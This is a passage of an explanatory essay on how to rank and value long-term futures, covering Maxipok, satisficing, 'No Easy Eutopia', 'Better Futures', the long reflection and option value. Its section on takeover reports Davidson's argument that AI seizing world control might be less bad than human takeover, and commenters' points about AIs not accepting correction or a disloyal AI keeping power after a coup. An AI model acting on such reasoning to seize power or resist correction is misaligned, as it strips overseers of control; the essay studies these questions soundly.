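The curve ends when humanity does, so immediate extinction has a total of zero. Ord also treats any existential catastrophe, meaning one that irrevocably destroys humanity's long-term potential, as worth approximately zero. But a curve can also fall below zero. A reader might compare five futures in a model of this kind and regard anything under 5 units a year as unacceptable.

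| Future | Total |
|---|---|
| −2 units a year for 1,000 years, then 1 unit a year for 9,000 | 7,000 |
| 1 unit a year for 1,000 years | 1,000 |
| Immediate extinction | 0 |
| −2 units a year for 1,000 years | −2,000 |
| −2 units a year for 10,000 years | −20,000 |

The reader would reject all five futures but could still rank them. Lasting longer makes a future with positive value better and one with negative value worse. The chance of recovery also matters a great deal when comparing the first and last futures, which begin with the same thousand years of misery.

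The ranking depends on where zero is. If the person scoring the years had set zero 3 units lower, each year of misery would count as +1, and 10,000 years of it would total 10,000. The second future would total only 4,000 and now rank lower. So anyone who compares futures by area must first decide which lives, or which years, are better than nothing. Someone who shares Tomasik's view of extreme suffering might score no year above zero, and would then rank extinction first.

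Whether a future's value is zero also depends on which beings count. In Tegmark's Conquerors scenario, an AI civilisation outlives humanity, and the value of that future needn't be zero if its members have experiences. A comment on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* discusses drawing the curve to show humanity's effects on all beings, in which case it might not stay at zero after humans were gone.

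Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) imagines an "Infernotopia", a future with value far below zero, in which the resources of the whole solar system support a vast number of beings living long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose people heading for that future could take a gamble that would either end civilisation painlessly or make the Infernotopia ten times larger. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, which Forethought finds at least fairly plausible, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the larger Infernotopia is less than one in ten. One decision is therefore better than the other, even though nobody would call any of these outcomes acceptable.

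The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simpler rule of thumb, known as Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule sorts futures into those that pass and those that fail, and then ranks policies by their chance of a pass. It ignores differences among the futures that pass. In Forethought's example, governments can form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future without it is worth 100 when people survive, the expected values are

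without the world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99

with the world government: 1.00 × 95 = 95.

Maxipok favours the world government even though it has the lower expected value. Choosing it would be worthwhile only if it removed more than 5 percentage points of risk. Bostrom thought the idea of existential risk was most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. In that case, a 5% difference among the good ones would rarely arise. Forethought doubts that futures divide this way, since a permanent world dictator, for example, could produce a society of almost any quality.

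Maxipok also doesn't help when every future is bad, which is when a ranking is needed most. If no policy has any chance of an OK outcome, every policy scores zero, and the rule can't distinguish a painless extinction from an Infernotopia.

### Takeover by humans or by AI

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares two futures that most people would reject outright, one in which AI systems seize control of the world and one in which a person or small group uses AI to seize it. Davidson describes the piece as a rough research note.

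Davidson compares how people and AI systems get their character. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, and people still benefit from behaving badly during their lives. Developers mostly try to reward AI systems for being kind and honest, and they can watch a system in training much more closely than society can watch a person. Davidson thinks the AI systems of early 2025 already lived up to human moral standards better than people do, and he expects that to continue on average.

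But a person or AI that takes over the world would not be an average one. Davidson points out that people know roughly how much human values vary but know much less about the values of future AI systems. To take invented numbers, suppose that nine in ten people would use absolute power in a way worth 5 and the tenth in a way worth −5, while nine in ten AIs would score 8 and the tenth −15. The AIs do better on average, scoring 5.7 against 4 for humans. But if only the worst tenth of each group ever seized power, an AI takeover would score −15 and a human one −5.

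Davidson doubts that the selection works quite this way. He argues that whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects the law and accepts human correction, and only partly on how good its goals are. Developers might give an AI decent goals but fail to teach it restraint. If half of the AIs that took over were of the better kind, their average in the invented example would be −3.5, slightly above the human figure.

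A human who seizes the whole world is also likely to be narcissistic and callous, because a takeover could select strongly for those traits. Humans are also more prone than AIs to revenge and sadism, which could produce futures with negative value. But a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth has less to gain from mistreating people. Davidson gives a lot of weight to competence, because he expects an AI able to seize the world to avoid enormous blunders that a human might make. He concedes that a human who took an AI's advice could avoid them too.

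He also gives a reason to doubt his optimism about AI. He expected developers to train future systems largely on automated tasks, which reward getting things done more than being kind. An AI with those drives might waste much of the future, though he thinks it would probably still create a good deal of value. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

Several readers disagreed in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One argued that AI systems trained by trial and error often learn goals quite different from the intended ones, which may make no sense to humans. The same commenter thought an AI takeover much more likely than a human one to cause extinction, since hardly any competent person wants that. Another replied that no human has ever had such complete power, and that a dictator who no longer needed other people might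 replace most of them with AIs. The first commenter still saw a large difference between that outcome and extinction, because the survivors of a tyranny might one day recover.

None of this is direct evidence, since nobody has seen either kind of takeover. Davidson makes a stronger case that human control isn't automatically safer than he does for which takeover would be worse. The ranking could change depending on how hard it is to give an AI the goals its developers intend, and he and his critics disagree about that.

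### The least bad option

Calling one catastrophe less bad than another can easily make it sound attractive, as Davidson's wording in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* shows. The first version, from January 2025, ended with him leaning towards "preferring AI even conditional on takeover". In the May version, he leaned towards thinking AI takeover "less bad".

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about small groups using AI to seize power, supposed that a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value but prevent an AI takeover, which would destroy nearly all of it. If the risk of AI takeover is 20% without a human takeover, the expected value is about 80% of the full amount, compared with 90% if a human takeover is certain. The commenter wrote that, on these assumptions, a human takeover "might be the best thing that could happen to humanity".

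The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. Another participant replied that anyone staging such a coup would have to trust the AI to carry it out, because most people would oppose it, and that this reliance would make it easy for a disloyal AI to keep the power. If the AI handed the power back, it was probably trustworthy already, and the risk of an AI takeover had been low. The coup would then mostly have replaced futures in which nobody took over.

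The Niskanen Center's *Political idealism leads us astray* describes a similar worry among revolutionaries who fought the reforms that led to European social democracy. They accepted that the reforms improved workers' lives, and feared that workers would therefore settle for a system that was still deeply unjust.

The usual reply is that ranking and rating are separate judgements, so someone can believe one kind of takeover is a tenth as bad as the other and still regard both as disasters to prevent. It helps if whoever publishes a ranking also says which futures are worse than extinction and which, if any, meet a stated minimum. Nussbaum's tragic question, which is whether any available option is free of serious moral wrongdoing, serves a similar purpose for policies.

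That reply shows that a ranking doesn't logically commit anyone to welcoming the top option, but people may still act as though it did. Another commenter on *AI-enabled coups* worried that leaders who fear a coup might put allies in charge of AI companies, so that anyone who seized power would be on their side. Such leaders would make a coup easier to carry out, even if they regarded every coup as a disaster.

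## Whether a good future can be good enough

It is easier to call extinction or a takeover bad than to judge a future in which everyone lives well but which is much worse than the best humanity could have achieved. Some people would happily settle for such a future, while others think settling could waste nearly everything worth having.

### Enough instead of the best

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for choosing a good enough option without searching for the best one. A person selling a house might decide on a satisfactory price and accept the first offer that reaches it. Simon thought people choose this way because they lack the time and information to compare every option. The seller, for example, can't know whether a better offer will come.

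The philosopher Michael Slote went further in the 1980s. He argued that people can reasonably choose less than the best even when they know that something better is available. Someone who has had a good lunch may turn down a snack that they would have enjoyed. Slote thought the same could hold in ethics. A hotel manager who gives stranded travellers a good room for free has done well, even without checking for the best one. Critics find this hard to accept when a better room would have been no harder to provide, because the travellers then get a worse room and nobody benefits.

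Sufficiency thresholds apply a similar idea to how much people have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it matters morally whether everyone has enough money, not whether everyone has the same amount. A moderate version of this view gives helping people reach the threshold priority over other improvements. A stronger version holds that gains above the threshold don't matter morally at all, so nothing important would be left to improve in a future where everyone had enough.

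For long-term futures, Simon's reason is more persuasive than Slote's. Nobody can survey all possible futures, and a civilisation that holds out for a better one may lose what it has. Bostrom's Maxipok rule also works like a threshold, since it counts every future without an existential catastrophe as acceptable. But people tend to set thresholds by what they lack. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of Cockaigne, a land in medieval myth where everyone stays young and has as much food and sex as they like. He thinks medieval peasants would probably regard today's rich countries as Cockaigne, although these countries are far from perfect.

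### The common-sense utopia

Many people today might consider a future good enough if it has abundance and freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, call this view "easygoing liberalism". Someone who holds it wants people to be able to live the lives they want, and doesn't much mind what they choose.

To test the view, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, and all are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others and can choose among many groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and science advances without endangering the world. Animals and digital minds suffer very little.

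Unlike every future in Tegmark's table, this one has no obvious cost, so it is a good test of whether a future can fall far short of the best even if nobody in it has a complaint. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that it can. They use "eutopia" for a future that is close to the best feasible one but needn't be perfect. Their "no easy eutopia" view is that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value that humanity could reach.

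### Measuring value with gambles

To say that one future is half as good as another, a person needs a unit of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and they place every other future by comparing it with a gamble between the two:

A future F has value *v*(F) = *p* if it is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise.

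Someone who thinks the common-sense utopia is exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best feasible future and a 30% chance of extinction values that utopia at 0.7. A future worth more than 0.9 is near-best, or a eutopia, and one worth more than 0.5 is mostly great. These cut-offs have no special moral importance, so going from 0.45 to 0.55 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.1 to 0.2.

The scale excludes moral views on which some futures can't be compared. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't consider such views unreasonable, but their conclusions don't apply to them.

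Defined this way, the no easy eutopia view is far from obvious. A eutopia is worth more than 0.9, so a 60% chance of one is worth more than 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which beats any future that isn't mostly great. If the common-sense utopia isn't mostly great, people should hope for a 60% chance of a eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction over a guaranteed common-sense utopia. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's user name) consider a gamble with only a 10% chance of the best future. They report that their intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia, but they think those intuitions are mistaken.

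### Flaws that contented people might not notice

Moorhouse and MacAskill base part of their case on history. Since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and rigid social ranks, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. Tens of billions of farmed animals now live in misery each year. They think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. People who disagree about animals usually see some other catastrophe in the modern world, such as abortion, the loss of species or extreme inequality. A future society could have an equally serious flaw without knowing it.

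A good future might, for example, have the wrong number of people. Philosophers disagree about how to compare populations of different sizes. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing. A critical-level view adds up how far each person's wellbeing is above or below some positive level. Suppose a society could support either of two populations, and the critical level is 10.

| | 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each | 1,000 billion people with a wellbeing of 5 each |
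|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1,000 billion | 5,000 billion |
| Critical-level view | 900 billion | −5,000 billion |

The larger population is five times as good as the smaller one on the total view, but worse than having nobody at all on the critical-level view. A society that followed the wrong view would lose most of the value it could have had, even if everyone in it were glad to be alive. The common-sense utopia may also be far too small. If value grows with the number of flourishing lives, a galaxy full of them could be billions of times better than a single solar system.

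A future with digital minds could go badly whether people own them or give them full rights. If people own them as they own software today, the minds might be much worse off than they could have been, even if they don't suffer. Owning them might also be wrong in itself, however much they enjoy their work. But if they get full rights, including the vote, they could multiply quickly and soon outvote humans. Anyone who thinks human values are especially important might then think nearly everything worthwhile had been lost.

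A society could also misunderstand what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count. Others believe that a life goes well when people get what they want, or that knowledge and friendship are good in themselves. These theories rarely conflict today, because money, health and education make people better off according to all of them. They could conflict more often once a civilisation can design new kinds of minds. It might fill the world with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but never learn or choose anything. A hedonist might think this future excellent, while someone who values friendship and achievement might think it nearly worthless.

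The last main example is the settlement of space. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first wave of settlers to capture essentially all the resources that anyone will ever have. If the first to arrive can keep what they find, a tiny group might end up with most of it. If everyone alive gets an equal share and can't easily trade it, many people may squander theirs. Some environmentalists would want most of the cosmos left alone, while other people would see an untouched galaxy of barren rock as a wasted opportunity.

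A future could have too little variety. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, observes that most theories of population ethics rank endless copies of the best life above a wide range of lives that are almost as good. He proposes a theory in which each near-duplicate adds less value than the one before.

All these examples are disagreements between moral views, and listing them doesn't show which view is right. An easygoing liberal can reply that people's free choices matter more than the size of the population or the variety of lives. But the examples do show that often no option is acceptable on every reasonable view. That should worry people who are unsure of their moral views much more than people who are certain of easygoing liberalism.

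### Value as a product

A serious mistake need not ruin a future that gets everything else right, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that it would if value works like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. They compare this to someone with good relationships, plenty of money and severe depression, whose wellbeing may be closer to average than to that of someone without depression. If a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, the average is 0.78 but the product is only 0.02.

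In their toy model, each of *N* factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and

*V* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ, with a mean of (½)^*N*.

With five factors, the mean score is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. A future better than three-quarters of the alternatives therefore has about 7% of the value of one better than 999 in 1,000.

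This result depends heavily on the assumptions that the factors multiply and are independent. The table compares the model with two variants. In the table, the best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile, as Moorhouse and MacAskill define it elsewhere in the essay.

| How the five factors combine | Average value | Best feasible value | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
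| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, all with the same score | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

Each factor has an average score of one half in all three cases. If the factors always rise and fall together, mostly-great futures become about twenty times as common. Some correlation seems likely, because a society that reasons well about digital minds would probably also reason well about population size. In the discussion below MacAskill and finm's summary, Moorhouse agrees that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any one of them.

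If a good score on one factor can make up for a bad score on another, as it can in an average, most futures are mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue for multiplying the scores instead, using analogies to wealth and personal wellbeing that make multiplication plausible but don't establish it.

The number of factors also matters. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, objected in the same discussion that if value depends on many factors, people who fix one will still get many others wrong. Fixing one might make the future ten times better, but only by raising it from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth. He thinks it would be far more valuable to protect worlds in which better reasoning and bargaining lead people to get things right systematically. MacAskill replied that this would be true with 100 factors but perhaps not with five, and that people could also try to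 improve all the factors together.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects instead that some futures could be worse than extinction, for instance if humanity spread suffering wildlife across the universe. Multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 can't represent such futures, because the result is never negative. If they are likely enough, giving humanity more power could do harm. MacAskill agrees that people should take these risks seriously, but his essays are mostly about how to make good futures better.

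### Surviving and flourishing

The answer affects what people should work on now. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, breaks the expected value of the future into two parts:

expected value = *S* × *F*,

where *S* is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century and *F* is the expected value of the future if it does. He uses 80% for *S* and 10% for *F* as an illustration, and says these figures are close to his own views.

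| | *S* | *F* | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 80% | 10% | 0.08 |
| Perfect survival | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Perfect flourishing | 80% | 100% | 0.80 |

Perfect survival adds 0.02 and perfect flourishing adds 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Even raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing every risk to survival.

An easygoing liberal might put *F* at 90%. The expected value would then start at 0.72, and perfect survival would add 0.18, but perfect flourishing only 0.08. The two problems are equally large when *S* equals *F*. People who think a typical good future is nearly as good as the best one have a strong reason to concentrate on survival. So do people who think humanity will probably not survive, and MacAskill acknowledges that his argument doesn't work for them.

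The calculation compares the size of the problems but leaves out how easy they are to solve. MacAskill considers this the best argument against his position, and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. He also points out that survival and flourishing aren't independent. A world that came close to extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated, so saving it may be worth less than the average value of *F* suggests.

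### Fussy and easygoing moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on the product model. They call a moral view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as mostly great, and "fussy" if it counts very few as mostly great, say under 1% of those that could follow survival. The percentage assumes that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best possible outcomes. By this standard, the product model with five independent factors is fussy.

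"No Easy Eutopia" begins with unbounded views, which set no limit on how much value a world can contain. It takes the linear version most seriously, on which twice the resources can produce twice the value. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Filling every galaxy with happy, free people might not be enough either. If the best use of resources produced ten times as much value per star as ordinary happy lives do, that future would achieve a tenth of the best feasible value.

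Moorhouse and MacAskill think a gap of this kind is likely because the best experiences seem far better than most others. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In a survey they call preliminary, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Both are weak evidence about what future civilisations could do with a star. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that Russell was exaggerating, but add that nobody knows what very different minds could experience.

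Linear views have their own serious problem. They imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Putting an upper limit on value is one way to avoid this. A limit might also seem to make a mostly-great future easier to reach, because a society could get close to the limit without using every galaxy.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that an upper limit on value usually doesn't make a view less fussy. Suppose the limit applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is so large that it very likely contains many other civilisations, and humanity can change its total value only slightly. A curve that levels off gradually is almost straight over a short stretch, so each galaxy humanity settles adds nearly as much value as the one before. In practice, this makes the view linear, and just as fussy as a linear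 view with no limit.

The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. If it is very high, the curve is again almost straight over the range that humans can reach. If it is low enough for the common-sense utopia to get at least halfway there, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Let *g* be the amount of good, *b* the amount of bad, and *f* a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A view can combine them in either of these ways:

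separately: *V* = *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*)

jointly: *V* = *f*(*g* − *b*)

Suppose a civilisation spans all 10²² stars within reach, and one part in 10²², or one star system's worth, is bad. If one star system's worth of good things is enough to bring value at least halfway to the limit, then on the separate view one star system's worth of bad things subtracts at least 0.5. The civilisation's value is then below 0.5, so it isn't mostly great, even though almost everything in it is good. On the joint view, subtracting one star system from 10²² makes hardly any difference, and the value stays close to 1.

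So a view escapes only if it has a low limit, applies that limit to humanity's own contribution, and subtracts the bad from the good before applying it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this kind of view implausible for several reasons. Suppose a future contained a million galaxies of horrors and just enough good things elsewhere to cancel them out. On this view, its value would be zero, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. The view can also rank an option above one that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

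A view that limits how good a future can be may also favour extinction, because it may set no limit on how bad a future can be. In one illustration, the worst feasible future scores −10,000. A one in 10,000 chance of that future would outweigh a 99.99% chance of the best one.

A commenter, OscarD, suggested multiplying people's average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar theory. He agreed that this approach avoids the problem of one star tipping the balance, but thought it would probably make near-term extinction look very good in expectation. OscarD accepted that this was an important weakness.

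These are real difficulties, but the linear view has one too, because it implies that we should sometimes risk losing a utopia for a chance at something better. The argument for fussiness depends on judging that the easygoing view has the worse problems. A view also isn't unlikely just because philosophers can construct many others. Someone very confident that the common-sense utopia would be close to the best could take that as strong evidence for the narrow kind of view that implies it.

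### Uncertainty about which view is right

A person who can't decide between moral views might average them. In an example that Moorhouse and MacAskill give, an unbounded view values the common-sense utopia at 0.0001 and two bounded views value it at 0.8. Someone who finds all three equally likely gets

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.53,

which makes the common-sense utopia mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this calculation because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this meant that the best feasible future was vastly better than it had seemed. Someone who kept that future's value at 1 would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of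 its former weight in choices about anything of a fixed size. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it absurd that a view should lose its influence because the universe turned out to be big.

Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give unbounded views more influence, but these methods give different results. Suppose a safe policy has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious policy has a 70% chance of a eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The simple average strongly favours the safe policy. A method that adjusts each view's scores so that they vary by the same amount slightly favours the safe policy. A method that compares the views two at a time, based on where each pair seems to agree about what is at stake, favours the ambitious one. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion about which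 method is right.

### Hoping for a gamble and taking it

Most people would be horrified by a government that gave up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 40% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a person can think one prospect is more valuable than another and still think it wrong to choose it, for example because it is wrong to take large risks with other people's lives. Their view therefore doesn't imply that anyone should take the gamble, but it is still odd to value the gamble more highly. They concede that it seems intuitively wrong to value tiny chances of grand futures as much as linear views do.

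The reply also leaves room for satisficing. Suppose a person accepts that the common-sense utopia is worth only 0.3 but regards it as the minimum acceptable future. The utopia is certain to meet that minimum, while the gamble has a 60% chance of meeting it. The person can therefore choose the utopia without disputing anything in *No Easy Eutopia*, which is about how good futures are, not which choices are permissible. The usual objection to Slote is that it makes no sense to turn down an improvement that has no downside. That objection doesn't apply here, because the gamble carries a 40% chance of losing everything.

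A strict threshold is harder to defend when improvements require little sacrifice. If people in the common-sense utopia could make it much better at no risk, perhaps by correcting a mistake about digital minds, someone who cares only about meeting the minimum would see no reason to do it. The moderate version of the sufficiency view does provide a reason, because on that view reaching the threshold takes priority but further gains still matter.

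### Small fractions of an enormous total

On an unbounded view, a future in which a hundred billion people live wonderful lives could score 0.0001 on this scale, barely above extinction, because the scale compares it with everything humanity could do with billions of galaxies. When astronomers raised their estimate of the size of the universe, the score of any world of a fixed size should have fallen sharply on such a view, although nobody in it would have been any worse off. The score therefore shows how much more was possible, but very little about what living there would be like.

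Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that many of the futures they score poorly would be wonderful in absolute terms. They also suggest why people find it hard to believe that such futures could fall far short. People often think one more achievement would make their lives nearly perfect, then notice what is still missing once they have it. The same could happen to a society that reached the future it had hoped for.

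Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* doubts that anyone can calculate the best future. It criticises MacAskill's theory of variety, but the objection applies equally to scores that use the best feasible future as a standard. It argues that people discover what is worth wanting by trying out different ways of life and arguing about them, so a theorist today can't know what later generations will learn. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and he would rather aim for a viatopia, a society that can find its way to one.

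Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that uncertainty is enough reason to think the common-sense utopia falls short. If there is a reasonable chance that some uses of resources are vastly better than ordinary happy lives, the expected value of the best use is very high. But this argument doesn't identify those uses, so people in the common-sense utopia couldn't use it to decide what to change.

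## The view that the choice should be postponed or divided

People who suspect that some unknown future is far better than any they can describe could wait and try to find out what it is. They could also let groups with different ideas each pursue their own. Either way, nobody has to pick one future from the table for everyone.

### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for waiting is the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) gathers early descriptions of it. The Global Priorities Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, imagined humanity spending perhaps tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately of value before taking an irreversible step such as spreading to the stars. Ord suggests centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested a million years.

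MacAskill's main reason for postponing the choice is that people have often been confident and wrong. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and MacAskill expects later generations to find mistakes as bad in today's views. He would first cut the risk of extinction to almost nothing and deal with the worst present problems, such as poverty. Perhaps ten billion people would then spend 10,000 years debating what matters, without committing civilisation to any one course. This would be a short delay if humanity lasts a billion years, because 10,000 years would be 0.001% of its history. That is like spending about seven hours of an 80-year life choosing a career.

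AI systems could supply arguments during the reflection, but MacAskill would leave the judgements to people, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it, because that would immediately close off the other options.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, which he calls viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a temporary stage that puts society on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. Similarly, a teenager with no idea what to do in life can still see that a good education will help.

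MacAskill describes such a state by adapting an idea from Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" help a society whatever future its members are aiming for. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low levels of catastrophic risk, and the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as people being able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments tending to win.

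The list isn't neutral between all the futures people might want. Someone who hopes for a peaceful version of Tegmark's Reversion has no use for more technology. Tomasik, who expects space colonisation to increase total suffering, might regard some capabilities on the list as dangerous. The goods are useful for reaching most futures, which is a weaker claim than the one in MacAskill's definition.

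MacAskill contrasts his approach with two others. The first is utopian planning, which means working out an ideal society and aiming for it. He thinks its record is poor, since many of the utopias designed since Plato's *Republic* now look like dystopias. The philosopher Karl Popper favoured the second, which he called piecemeal engineering. As MacAskill describes it, reformers solve the most urgent problems one by one, without acting on any larger picture of where society should go.

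MacAskill sees a lot in favour of piecemeal reform but doubts that it can cope with the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems would come at once. Reformers would have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down so that people could become wiser and better coordinated. Without a larger aim, he argues, they might choose quick gains that make the long-term future worse. A follower of Popper could answer that losing the ability to change course is itself an urgent problem. The two approaches would then often lead to the same policies. They would differ most on reforms that solve a pressing problem by giving up options, such as ending a war by setting up a permanent world government.

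### Directions without a destination

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, also leave open which future to aim for. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change a person's political priorities, whatever those priorities are now. Suppose one person rates the importance of economic equality at 2 out of 10 and another rates it at 7. If something special about the new situation is a reason to add 2, they should move to 4 and 9. They would still disagree about how much equality matters, but they could agree on which way to adjust their ratings. Bostrom and his co-authors call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical idea of an arrow at every point showing which way to move.

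They derive twelve desiderata, or desirable features of policy, under four headings. The table gives an example of each.

| Heading | What would be special about the situation | Direction for policy |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | A failure of global coordination could be catastrophic | Make sure that someone can stabilise the world if only drastic measures would prevent a catastrophe |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk, including people who have never heard of AI | Give everyone alive at the time a share of the benefits |
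| Population | People could create vast numbers of digital minds and mistreat them unnoticed | Prevent the mistreatment, and coordinate decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | Events may outrun laws and institutions | Become able to decide quickly and adapt the rules |

People who would never agree on a final future can still agree on this method. But it doesn't specify how far to go, or what to do when two desiderata conflict. For example, the drastic measures under efficiency might include a single decision-making agency with power over the whole world, while continuity is a reason to avoid concentrating power more than necessary. Anyone writing a policy would have to decide how much efficiency to give up for continuity, or the reverse.

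### What waiting is worth

The economic term for the benefit of keeping a choice open is option value. Waiting pays when

expected gain from learning > expected cost of delay.

Suppose humanity can settle the galaxies in one of two ways, and thinks each equally likely to be the right one. The right way is worth 1 and the wrong way 0.1, so choosing now has an expected value of 0.55. If reflection would raise the chance of choosing correctly to 90%, choosing later has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, an expected gain from learning of 0.36.

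A catastrophe could end everything during the delay, so in this example waiting is better only if the chance of surviving the wait is above 0.55 / 0.91, or about 60%. For a wait of 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to stay below about one in 20,000. Tegmark's illustrative figure for accidental nuclear war alone was one in a thousand per year, and he thought the real risk was higher. MacAskill therefore has good reason to put safety before reflection.

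How bad a delay would be also depends on what people value. To someone who adds up value over billions of years, losing 10,000 years is trivial. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might lead to medicine that stops ageing. If that medicine came too late, people who care a lot about their own survival or their families' could lose nearly everything they hoped for.

Lukas Gloor, who writes about how to prevent suffering, thinks people overrate the benefit of making sure humanity survives and leaving moral questions to wiser descendants. In a passage that MichaelA reproduces, he argues that if careful and compassionate people end up in control, they will already have averted most of the bad futures. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return and such people never get to decide.

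To add Gloor's objection to the example, suppose that only half of all waits end with careful people in charge, and that the rest lead to a future worth 0.1. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.505, which is less than the value of choosing now. Gloor still accepts that later generations will know more, and that this option value is a real reason to reduce the risk of extinction, though a weaker one than its supporters suggest. People can also raise the chance that a wait ends well, which is the aim of MacAskill's conditions for steering.

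### Who guards the wait, and who ends it

Keeping civilisation safe and uncommitted to any one future for thousands of years would be a huge political undertaking. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, points out that many small local choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that nobody could practically reverse. He argues that preventing all such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

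A defender could propose to ban only changes that are impossible to reverse, and allow those that are just hard to reverse. Launching spacecraft that copy themselves and settle other galaxies might count as impossible to reverse, while founding a new religion or city would not. This ban would be much narrower, but somebody would still have to watch everyone able to build such a spacecraft. And since people could undo almost anything short of extinction with enough effort, somebody would have to decide how hard a change must be to undo before it is banned.

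A safe waiting state may therefore depend on an irreversible decision. Tegmark's Gatekeeper could protect a long reflection, but if people couldn't switch it off, they would have made one of the choices they meant to defer. MacAskill's conditions create a similar tension, because he wants to keep a wide variety of futures possible but also wants the institutions that do this to be hard to overturn. A reliable procedure for reforming those institutions could satisfy both conditions, but people who want to seize power might also be able to use it.

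Someone must also decide when the reflection is over. Imagine that 100 groups are each able to start settling space, and that in any year each has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so without permission. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead within 1,000 years is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^(100 × 1,000) ≈ 63%.

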